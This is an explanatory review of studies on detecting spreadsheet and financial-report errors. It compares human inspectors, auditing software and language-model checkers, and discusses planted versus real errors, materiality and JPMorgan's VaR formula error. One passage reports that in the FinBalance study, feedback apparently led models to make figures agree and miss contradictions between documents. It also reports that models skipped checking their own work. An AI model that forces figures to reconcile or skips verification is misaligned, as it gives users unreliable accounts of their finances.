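A set of 43 clean statements is too small to show that a checker almost never raises false alarms. If a checker raises none in n clean cases, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson confidence interval is 1.96² ÷ (n + 1.96²). Claude Sonnet 4 raised none in 43, which gives an upper limit of 8.2%, so its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 8%.

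That range makes a big difference when errors are rare. If a share π of statements is wrong, and a checker has detection rate r and false-positive rate f, its precision is

πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are wrong. At a detection rate of 79% and a false-positive rate of 8.2%, the checker flags about 40 of the wrong statements and about 78 of the 950 correct ones. Only about a third of its roughly 118 flags mark actual errors.

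| Checker and assumed false-positive rate | Wrong statements flagged, of 50 | Correct statements flagged, of 950 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, 1% | 40 | 10 | About 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 8.2% | 40 | 78 | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 20.9% | 25 | 199 | 11% |
| GPT-4.1, 95.3% | 50 | 905 | 5% |

The rates for Gemma and GPT-4.1 come from the unrounded cases. GPT-4.1's flags would be almost worthless, since 5% of statements picked at random would also contain errors. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, a checker would have to pass about 380 clean statements without a false alarm.

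Even when the exact rules detected an error, they pointed to the right line only 63% of the time.

### Auditing programs against human inspectors

The mechanical checks most often available to spreadsheet users are static analysis programs. These search a workbook for suspicious patterns, such as a formula that refers to a blank cell, and mark cells for someone to examine. Unlike a full recomputation, they don't start from a description of what the spreadsheet should calculate.

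Aurigemma and Panko tried two of these programs on the 44 spreadsheets in which their student inspectors had found 54 of the 97 natural errors. Each inspector had checked one spreadsheet, a company's two-year income forecast, without knowing whether it had any errors.

Five more students ran Excel's Error Check and a commercial program called Spreadsheet Professional on the same files. They knew where the errors were and only had to decide whether each program had flagged them usefully, with instructions to give the programs the benefit of the doubt.

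With 97 errors, five students and two programs, there were 970 chances to record a useful flag, and the students recorded five (0.5%). That rate understates the programs' performance, because it counts the same program's failure on the same error up to five times. A fairer comparison counts each error once, which gives 5 of 97, or about 5%, still far below the 56% that people found. One student recorded all five flags. The other four recorded none, though they presumably saw much the same output.

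The programs probably did badly because most of the errors were in the builder's plan. A formula that consistently uses the wrong method doesn't create the odd patterns that the programs search for. In their later journal article, Aurigemma and Panko also report that the programs performed very poorly in every category of error. However, the students weren't randomly assigned to the two methods, and the 2010 comparison left out Spreadsheet Professional's maps of each sheet, which can reveal errors that its flags miss.

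The 2010 paper also has a results table whose row and column totals don't agree. The inspectors' 39 planning errors and 11 execution errors add up to 50, not 54. According to a note, four errors couldn't be classified, but the two categories already account for all 97 errors. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main result.

### What programs find and people miss

Programs did better on planted errors. In *Spreadsheet Auditing Software* (2010), Nixon and O'Hara tested several tools on a spreadsheet with 17 planted errors, and the best two scored at least 80%. But Nixon had planted the errors and judged most of the results, so he knew what to look for.

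Anderson's experiment allows a closer comparison because 65 people and 11 programs faced the same 15 planted errors. The program scores, as Aurigemma and Panko report them, are averages that include part marks for near misses:

| Planted error | People | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% | 55% |
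| Formula leaves out part of a range | 52% | 55% |
| Formula has 25 instead of C25 | 55% | 36% |
| Formula omits a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Formula does operations in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Average of all 15 errors | 37% | 27% |

People were better on average, but the programs were far better at finding numbers stored as text. The programs' smaller leads on the next three errors could be due to chance.

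A person and a program should work well together because they are good at different things. Assuming that each score is the chance of finding that error and that the two work independently, one person and one average program would find about 54% of the 15 errors, while two people would find about 55%. On this test, a program would add almost as much as a second inspector, probably at much lower cost.

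### Audits with and without a tool

Auditors can both run a program and read the formulas themselves. Trained auditors did both in Powell, Baker and Lawson's *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (2008), which covered 50 spreadsheets from companies, public bodies and the web. The auditors first ran two programs, then examined maps of each sheet, checked the flagged cells, and finally read all the remaining formulas.

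Powell and colleagues found 483 separate errors. The maps revealed 44% of them, Spreadsheet Professional's automated tests 34%, reading formulas 18%, and the other program, XL Analyst, 3%. The order of the checks affects these shares, because an error already found on a map was no longer there for a later reader to find. Powell and colleagues acknowledge this but still believe that auditing software works far better than reading formulas unaided. Their study can't confirm that belief because it had no group that worked without software.

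The maps also depend on human judgement. A map labels each cell as text, a number or a formula, and shows which formulas are copies of a neighbour. If a row of copied formulas has a typed number in the middle, the map makes the break easy to see, and the auditor decides whether it is a mistake. Using the maps this way produced few false alarms. The automated tests raised 62,719 flags, 90% of them false, and missed 64% of the cells with errors.

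Two plausible errors survived in the paper itself. It reports that the tests caught 1,757 of 4,855 wrong cells and missed 3,089, but the difference is 3,098. The text gives the largest number of formulas in a workbook as 63,371, while a table gives 63,731. Both errors look like swapped digits, which change a number by a multiple of 9 (here, 9 and 360). Subtraction corrects the first, but the original data is needed to tell which formula count is right.

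For *Auditing spreadsheets: With or without a tool?*, Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues (2016) interviewed eight auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in the Netherlands about what they thought of such tools. The auditors watched a presentation about the program, PerfectXL, because it wasn't ready. Nobody audited a spreadsheet, and the study has no detection rates.

Five of the eight liked the diagrams that show how a spreadsheet fits together, and none opposed them. Three favoured the automatic risk warnings, four were doubtful and one was against them. These opinions fit the results from Powell's audits, although Hermans had founded the company that developed PerfectXL. One auditor assumed that a sheet the program coloured green would be correct, which the evidence from the earlier programs suggests is dangerous.

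### Letting a program do the sums

Language models can also hand the mechanical part of a check to a program. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in two ways. As a judge, the model read the evidence and decided whether an answer was right. In the other setup, it only picked out the relevant figures, with their units and periods. A program then confirmed that the quoted figures were in the evidence, recalculated the answer where it could, and accepted the answer, rejected it or declined to decide.

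On 600 answers about subtotals in company filings, the judge decided correctly 58% of the time. The setup with the program was right in 97% of the cases it decided, and it declined very few. The judge rejected 247 correct answers, compared with 17 for the program. The program could also use the company's filed data and formulas, which the judge didn't have, so the gap isn't due to recomputation alone.

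Two other sets of questions gave a fairer comparison, because the evidence for both methods was limited to a passage and a table. The program still made far more correct decisions, 82% against 38% on one set and 90% against 41% on the other. Nearly all of this gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. The answers each method accepted were right about equally often, 89% and 85% of the time on the first set and 92% and 93% on the second. As in Panda's test, the model's main weakness was raising false alarms. The program also declined to decide more often, which leaves more work for a person.

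*FormaFin* (2026) gives a more impressive result for a narrower task. It uses a small model to write formulas for questions about debt covenants, then compares the results with other language models' answers. This check caught between 95.6% and 99.7% of the wrong answers. Even for a model that was right only 24% of the time, 99% of the answers that passed the check were correct. The system also flags every question its formula can't answer, so a flagged answer isn't always wrong.

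Recomputation can also make a model worse at noticing other problems. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave models invoices, bank statements and other documents from made-up businesses. The models had to record each transaction and total them in a balance sheet, unless the documents contradicted each other, in which case they had to report the contradiction instead.

Many models recorded the transactions better than they added them up. When a program totalled DeepSeek Chat's entries, the balance sheet was right in 47% of cases, compared with 7% for the model's own balance sheet. The researchers then showed three other models where their balance sheets differed from the program's totals and let them revise once. This raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points.

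However, the same feedback made the models less likely to identify contradictions between documents. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by 52 points and Qwen 3 235B's by 17. Gemini 3 Flash's fell by 13, which could be due to chance. Tumpati and colleagues suggest that the feedback led models to make the figures agree instead of questioning the documents. Some of the students who used double entry made a similar mistake by forcing two versions of the data to match.

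Giving a model a calculator doesn't help if the model doesn't use it. The models in FinBalance rarely used optional tools, and the large gains came only when the researchers ran the check for them. *FrontierFinance* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 built financial models without meaningfully checking their work, even for basic consistency.

### The right sum on the wrong figure

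A model can calculate wrongly or choose the wrong thing to calculate. Using code largely prevents the first error, but the code can still correctly perform the wrong calculation. *MoCA-Agent* (2026) uses the term "silent miscomputation" for cases where a program runs without trouble but gives a wrong number.

In one example from Guan and colleagues, an AI agent had to work out how important one of Caterpillar's business segments was. It divided the segment's revenue by the whole company's revenue and got 19.1%. It should have divided by the combined revenue of the reportable segments, which gives 17.5%. A check that only repeated the agent's division would get 19.1% again and miss the error.

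Errors in choosing evidence or methods seem to be much more common than errors in arithmetic. Guan and colleagues used a language model to sort 190 wrong answers from financial agents by their main cause. Only two came from errors in arithmetic, signs or accounting identities, while 32 came from a wrong definition, method or interpretation, and 145 from missing, wrong or unsupported evidence. No person checked the sorting, so the exact counts are uncertain.

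Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) scored the two failures separately in *NumTrace*. They put 540 questions about company filings to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. One check tested whether a number's digits and arithmetic matched its source. Another tested whether the number belonged to the right company, item, period and unit.

Between 95% and 99% of each model's figures passed the first check. Of the figures that failed at least one check, 68% to 82% had the right digits and arithmetic but the wrong meaning. For example, GPT-6 Astra reported that the Point72 investment group held 256 shares in a company. The number was in the filing, but only one firm in the group held 256 shares. The whole group held 2,854,645.

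The design of the test explains part of this pattern. A program evaluated the models' formulas, so the models had few chances to make arithmetic errors. Zhu and colleagues also counted correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs as a failure of meaning. Without the cases where a wrong result was the only sign of such a failure, the share falls to between 54% and 72%.

### Errors that only one method caught

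Exact rules were most useful for catching cross-statement errors. Panda's 15 rules found all 24 such errors among the 105 cases, while Gemma 3 27B missed six and Llama 4 Maverick missed three. In Anderson's test, only programs reliably found a number stored as text.

Judgement caught errors in method that recomputing the result would have missed. In *MBABench* (2026), an AI agent's formula for a company's earnings over the previous 12 months used a range that was off by one quarter. The quarterly figures were so similar that the result still matched the expected value. A program comparing the two would have passed the formula, but a language model reading the workbook found the wrong range. People also found 39 of the 81 planning errors in the student spreadsheets, while the static analysis programs found two.

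Finding a believable wrong input still requires tracing it to its source. None of the 11 programs found Anderson's typing error in the data. The auditors in Powell's study recorded six wrong inputs among 483 errors. Nearly all the inputs may have been correct, but the auditors had only the finished workbooks and no records to check them against.

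## Whether planted errors stand in for real ones, and whether the survivors matter

Most detection rates for human and model reviewers come from studies of planted errors. But a company wants to know how many real errors its reviewers will miss, and whether those errors would change a decision. There is much less evidence on real errors, and the results depend heavily on how researchers collected the errors.

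### How planting can mislead

A planted error can leave traces that a real one wouldn't. Claude Sonnet 4 found every error in Panda's accounts at first, but 79% once Panda rounded the altered figures. Planting an error also tends to make the document contradict itself. If an accountant enters North's sales as 421 in a live spreadsheet, every table that uses the figure updates to match, and nothing in the finished report conflicts. FIND can't include an error like that, because each of its planted errors has to contradict something else in the document.

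The number of errors per document also matters. FIND has one planted error per document, while Panko put eight in a small spreadsheet. Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 81% to 46% when Ribes and colleagues put all 72 errors in one workbook, so a score measured at one error density may not hold at another.

Researchers also choose which types of error to plant. Lovering and colleagues suggested a type for each document in FIND, and the experts planted 204 numerical inconsistencies, 108 structural ones and 63 of other kinds. GPT-5 found 68% of the numerical ones but only 54% of the structural ones. A different mix of error types would have changed its average of 64%.

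The experts planted most errors early in the documents, with the conflicting passages 30% of the way through on average. About three-quarters of the inconsistencies that GPT-5 reported were in the first half, so the experts may have put errors where the model was most likely to report them.

The most important difference between planted and real errors is probably that nobody has had a chance to catch the planted ones, whereas an error in a published report has already got past its author and usually several other readers. Suppose a draft has 50 easy errors, which each reviewer has a 95% chance of finding, and 50 hard ones, which each has a 31% chance of finding. The first reviewer finds 63 of the 100 and leaves about 37, nearly all of them hard. A second, equally good reviewer would also have found 63% of the errors in the original draft, but finds only about 13 of the remaining 37, or 35%.

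People seem to find unreviewed natural errors about as easily as planted ones. Aurigemma and Panko's inspectors found 56% of the errors that students had made in their own spreadsheets, compared with 63% in experiments with planted errors. The researchers could calculate a rate because they knew the correct answer to the students' task. Auditing programs did much worse on natural errors than on planted ones. They found about 5% of the students' errors, while a different set of programs averaged 27% on Anderson's planted errors.

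### Known errors in published documents

Lovering and colleagues also tested models on 45 financial reports in which analysts had found real inconsistencies, mostly in sums over long tables. The best models found 7% to 11% of these, or about three to five of the 45. Models with openly available parameters found 0% to 4%. The sample is small, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 45 is still only about 24%.

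Natural errors in general may not be this hard to find. The known errors in these reports involved an average of 19 passages or figures each, compared with 5 for the planted errors, because noticing a wrong total means adding up a whole column. The researchers only prompted the models to look for inconsistencies and didn't have a program add up the columns.

The other inconsistencies GPT-5 found in these reports also suggest that 7% to 11% is too low for natural errors as a whole. In a sample of 25 reports, it flagged about four inconsistencies per report, and experts accepted about two of them. If those two were a tenth of all the inconsistencies present, each report would contain about 20, which seems too many for published accounts. More likely, the analysts had found a kind of error that models are especially bad at finding, and GPT-5 had found others that the analysts hadn't reported.

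The model did better on research papers. The researchers compared successive versions of computational linguistics papers and picked 25 whose authors later corrected an inconsistency. Given the uncorrected versions, the model found 12 of the 25 known errors (48%). With so few papers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 67%, so it might be no lower than the rate for planted errors. The papers were also less than half as long as the financial reports on average, and the models may have seen the corrected versions in training.

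Both sets contain only errors that a person eventually found. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this bias for the research papers, where an error counted only if the authors could notice and fix it. The financial reports have the same bias, since analysts who add up long tables will mostly find wrong totals. A wrong input that fits everything around it would rarely get into either set, so neither rate applies to errors like the swapped digits in the regional sales sheet.

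It can be difficult to decide whether a suspected natural error is really an error. When financial experts separately judged the possible errors GPT-5 had flagged, they agreed on only 59% and had to settle the rest by discussion.

### What auditors can't count

Audits of working spreadsheets avoid the problems of planted errors, but they miss an unknown number of errors. The true error rate is therefore at least as high as the reported rate, provided that everything the auditors count is really an error.

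Powell, Lawson and Baker audited 50 spreadsheets and found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells. They later explained in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2007) that, without access to the developers, they sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they couldn't be sure it was wrong.

For the 2007 study, 25 volunteer developers at two consulting companies, a large financial firm, a manufacturer and a college each supplied one spreadsheet. Two researchers audited each spreadsheet separately, pooled their findings and discussed each suspected problem with the developer. When they confirmed an error, they corrected it and recorded how much the most important affected result changed.

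The auditors raised 381 issues, but only 117 turned out to be errors. If they had counted every issue without asking the developers, they would have reported more than three times as many errors. The developers may also have persuaded the auditors to dismiss some real errors, and some errors surely escaped both auditors. If the two of them found 60% to 80% of the errors, Panko's estimate for team inspection, the 25 spreadsheets contained about 146 to 195 errors.

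| Organization (five spreadsheets each) | Issues raised | Confirmed errors | Errors that changed a result | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First large company | 79 | 17 | 8 | $110.5 million |
| Second large company | 122 | 23 | 17 | $74.0 million |
| First consulting company | 60 | 7 | 4 | $4.9 million |
| College | 115 | 70 | 41 | $13.4 million |
| Second consulting company | 5 | 0 | 0 | None |

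The errors were very unevenly spread. Two of the college's spreadsheets had 66 of the 117 errors, while nine of the 25 spreadsheets had none. A test with exactly one error in every document doesn't match this pattern well.

### How much the errors changed

Of the 117 errors, 47 had no effect on any result. Often a formula referred to the wrong cell, but that cell happened to contain the same value as the right one. In the regional sales sheet, a formula that bases West's commission on South's sales would give the right answer in any year when the two regions sold the same amount, but the error would still be there the next year.

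Most of the other 70 errors had modest effects. Powell and colleagues could calculate a percentage change for 66 of them, and for 47 of those it was less than 10%. But four errors changed a result by more than 100%, and the largest in dollar terms was about $110 million.

Powell and colleagues suggest that developers watch their main results and fix most of the errors that affect those results, so the errors that survive tend to be harmless. Some developers knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but left it because the answer was correct or close enough. This reasonably explains many of the errors, but it assumes that developers can tell when a main result is wrong.

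The study may also make spreadsheets look better than they are, because the volunteers chose which ones to submit and the auditors couldn't check most of the inputs. Choosing which result to measure took judgement, since many spreadsheets had hundreds of final results and no obvious main one.

People don't necessarily take more care when more is at stake. One of the best spreadsheets scheduled staff at a medical practice, where a mistake would have been easy to notice and fix. But the spreadsheets a financial firm used to calculate tax bills in the billions were complicated and error-prone.

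### The company with no errors

The second consulting company was small, with highly educated staff and a culture that Powell and colleagues say "demands excellence". They found its five spreadsheets well designed, well documented and free of errors.

Croll (2008), in *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence*, tested whether one company's five clean spreadsheets could be luck and put the chance at about 0.03%. That is too low, because Croll picked out the company after seeing its results. A fairer figure is the chance that any of the five organizations would get five clean spreadsheets if the nine clean ones were distributed at random. There are 53,130 ways to choose 5 spreadsheets from 25, and 126 ways to choose 5 from the 9 clean ones, so the chance is 5 × 126 ÷ 53,130, or about 1.2%. The company was probably better than the others.

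Why it was better is less clear. Croll infers that it must have used repeated cell-by-cell inspection or some other strict process. Powell and colleagues don't report any such process, and they say most developers in the study did no testing as such.

Croll also proposes a "Clean Sheet Test", in which auditors pick five of an organization's spreadsheets at random and check whether all five are free of errors that change a result. In the other four organizations, 45% of spreadsheets met that standard, so an organization with typical spreadsheets would pass about 1.8% of the time (0.45⁵). But an organization where 20% of spreadsheets contain such errors would still pass 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so passing does not guarantee that the next spreadsheet is free of them.

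Both papers contain plausible errors of their own. Powell and colleagues give the number of errors as 117 in one sentence and 177 in the next. Croll's text repeats 177 and says that 79 errors changed a result, but the totals in Croll's table are 117 and 70. Croll also describes 16 of 20 spreadsheets as 75% instead of 80%. A reader can catch all of these with simple arithmetic or by comparing the text with the table.

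### Do managers notice the errors that matter?

Spreadsheet errors don't always lead to bad decisions, because someone may notice the problem first or rely on other information. For *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making* (2005), Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann interviewed 45 executives, senior managers and analysts in companies, government and nonprofits about how such errors affect decisions. They found most of the interviewees through personal contacts, so the sample isn't representative.

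All but one of the participants had come across spreadsheet errors, and 76% mentioned inaccurate data, the most common type. Of the 44 whose views were clear, 25 were strongly concerned about the consequences. Of the other 19, nine didn't use spreadsheets for important decisions, while ten did but still weren't very worried.

Some managers thought that experienced people would catch any error large enough to matter. Nearly all of them (96%) used what Caulkins and colleagues call a "sniff test", a quick look at whether the main results seem reasonable, while 60% used cross-footing, 13% used test cases and 7% used auditing software. Others said that a spreadsheet is only one of several things they consider, so a wrong figure might not change their decisions.

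The sniff test helps catch errors that look wrong. A manager who expects total sales of about 1,000, and accepts anything within 10%, would question the short sum of 717 but accept the typed total of 1,010, the 1,009 from the swapped digits and the 986 from the stale figure. Plausible errors pass this test by definition, so trusting the test is no reason to dismiss them.

An error of about 1% in a total is often too small to matter for the total itself, but it can matter for figures that depend on it. If the company's costs are 980, its correct profit is 20. The swapped digits raise sales by only 0.9%, but they raise profit by 45%, to 29. If the company's profits vary a lot from year to year, 29 might look normal.

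A small percentage can also be a lot of money. In one of the spreadsheets Powell's team audited, the largest percentage change was 3.6% and the largest dollar change was $13.9 million. With a new project or an unusual investment, nobody may have a good enough idea of the right answer to notice even a large error.

Caulkins and colleagues heard of large errors that had gone unnoticed. One analyst found an error worth several million dollars by "dumb, blind luck" on the night of a board presentation. A formula pointed to a blank cell, which cut out a significant part of the analysis, and many people had already looked at the results without noticing. A large nonprofit relied for several years on a faulty worksheet to calculate returns on investment, which affected contracts worth about $10 million. People who use a faulty spreadsheet for that long may start to judge what is reasonable by its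 wrong results.

The interviews can't show how often this happens, because managers can report only the errors that someone found. A manager who has never seen a large error get through may have good reviewers, or may not know about the errors the reviewers missed.

Important spreadsheets sometimes get less review than ordinary ones. At least eight interviewees described such cases, where the work was confidential, the deadline was short, or a senior executive had done the analysis alone.

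### JPMorgan's risk spreadsheet

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose payouts depend on whether borrowers default. The chief investment office, which made the trades, tracked its risk using value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a given period except in unusually bad conditions. According to Treasury & Risk's *spreadsheet snags* (2013), the bank's own January 2013 report on the losses attributed them partly to a spreadsheet formula error that made VaR too low.

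According to the report, which the podcast Dear Analyst quotes, the error was in calculating relative changes in hazard rates and correlation estimates. A hazard rate measures how likely a borrower is to default within a given time. Forensic Legibility, a website of case studies, explains that the spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average.

If a rate moves from a to b, the spreadsheet was meant to calculate the relative change as (b − a) ÷ ((a + b)/2). It instead calculated (b − a) ÷ (a + b), which is half as much. For a rise from 2.0% to 2.2%, it would give a change of about 4.8% instead of 9.5%. Halving every change also halves the volatility, which measures how much the changes vary and is an input to VaR.

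A reviewer would have had little reason to doubt the result. A change of 4.8% is as believable as one of 9.5%, and because the formula shrinks every change by the same factor, volatile periods still look more volatile than calm ones. Metrick (2019), in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, says VaR appeared to fall by half as soon as the office adopted a new VaR model on January 30, 2012. A new model can give a lower figure for good reasons, so the fall didn't prove that anything was wrong. Recalculating one relative change by hand from the intended definition would have exposed the error.

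The spreadsheet error didn't cause JPMorgan's trades, though people often say it cost the bank $6 billion, and Dear Analyst calls it "The $6.2B Excel error". Before the office adopted the new model, it had already built up very large positions and exceeded its VaR limit for four days in a row in January. According to *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss*, the bank's report blamed a misguided attempt to stay profitable while reducing risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to decide how much capital a bank needs. The bank had already said in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that the office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems were poor.

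The error did make the positions look safer than they were, which may have delayed a decision to reduce them. Nobody can say how much smaller the loss would have been with the correct figure, because managers might have ignored that too. This account also comes largely from JPMorgan Chase itself, which noted in the *Form 8-K* (2013) announcing the report that regulators and others might see the facts differently.

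### When a small error is material

An error can be material without costing billions. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) gives the SEC staff's views on how companies and auditors should decide whether an error is material. It starts with a company whose errors together overstate net income by 4% and earnings per share by $0.02. Management and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial because no item is off by more than 5%.

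The staff reject this reasoning. They ask whether a reasonable person would probably consider the error important. In their example, a company reports earnings of $0.52 per share when the correct figure is about $0.50. If analysts had expected $0.51, the error would hide that the company had fallen short.

The bulletin lists other circumstances that can make a small error material. The error might hide a change in a trend, for instance, or help managers qualify for a bonus. It also matters whether the company could have measured the item precisely. An error of 9 in sales figures taken directly from a billing system is harder to excuse than the same error in an estimate of what a lawsuit might cost.

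Both the sniff test and the 5% rule judge an error mainly by its size, so an error that passes one will often pass the other. Materiality depends on how the figure will be used, which a reviewer can't tell from the figure alone. In the research papers, Lovering and colleagues found no inconsistency that changed a paper's conclusions. But the financial experts they interviewed said even simple inconsistencies in financial documents can lead to significant penalties.

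The SEC staff also say companies should consider errors both separately and together. If North's sales are too high by 9 and South's are too low by 9, total sales are correct, but the gap between the regions appears to be 125 instead of 107. Errors in the same direction add up, so three that each raise profit by 2% raise it by 6% together. If reviewers find only one of the three, the company may reasonably dismiss it as too small to matter.
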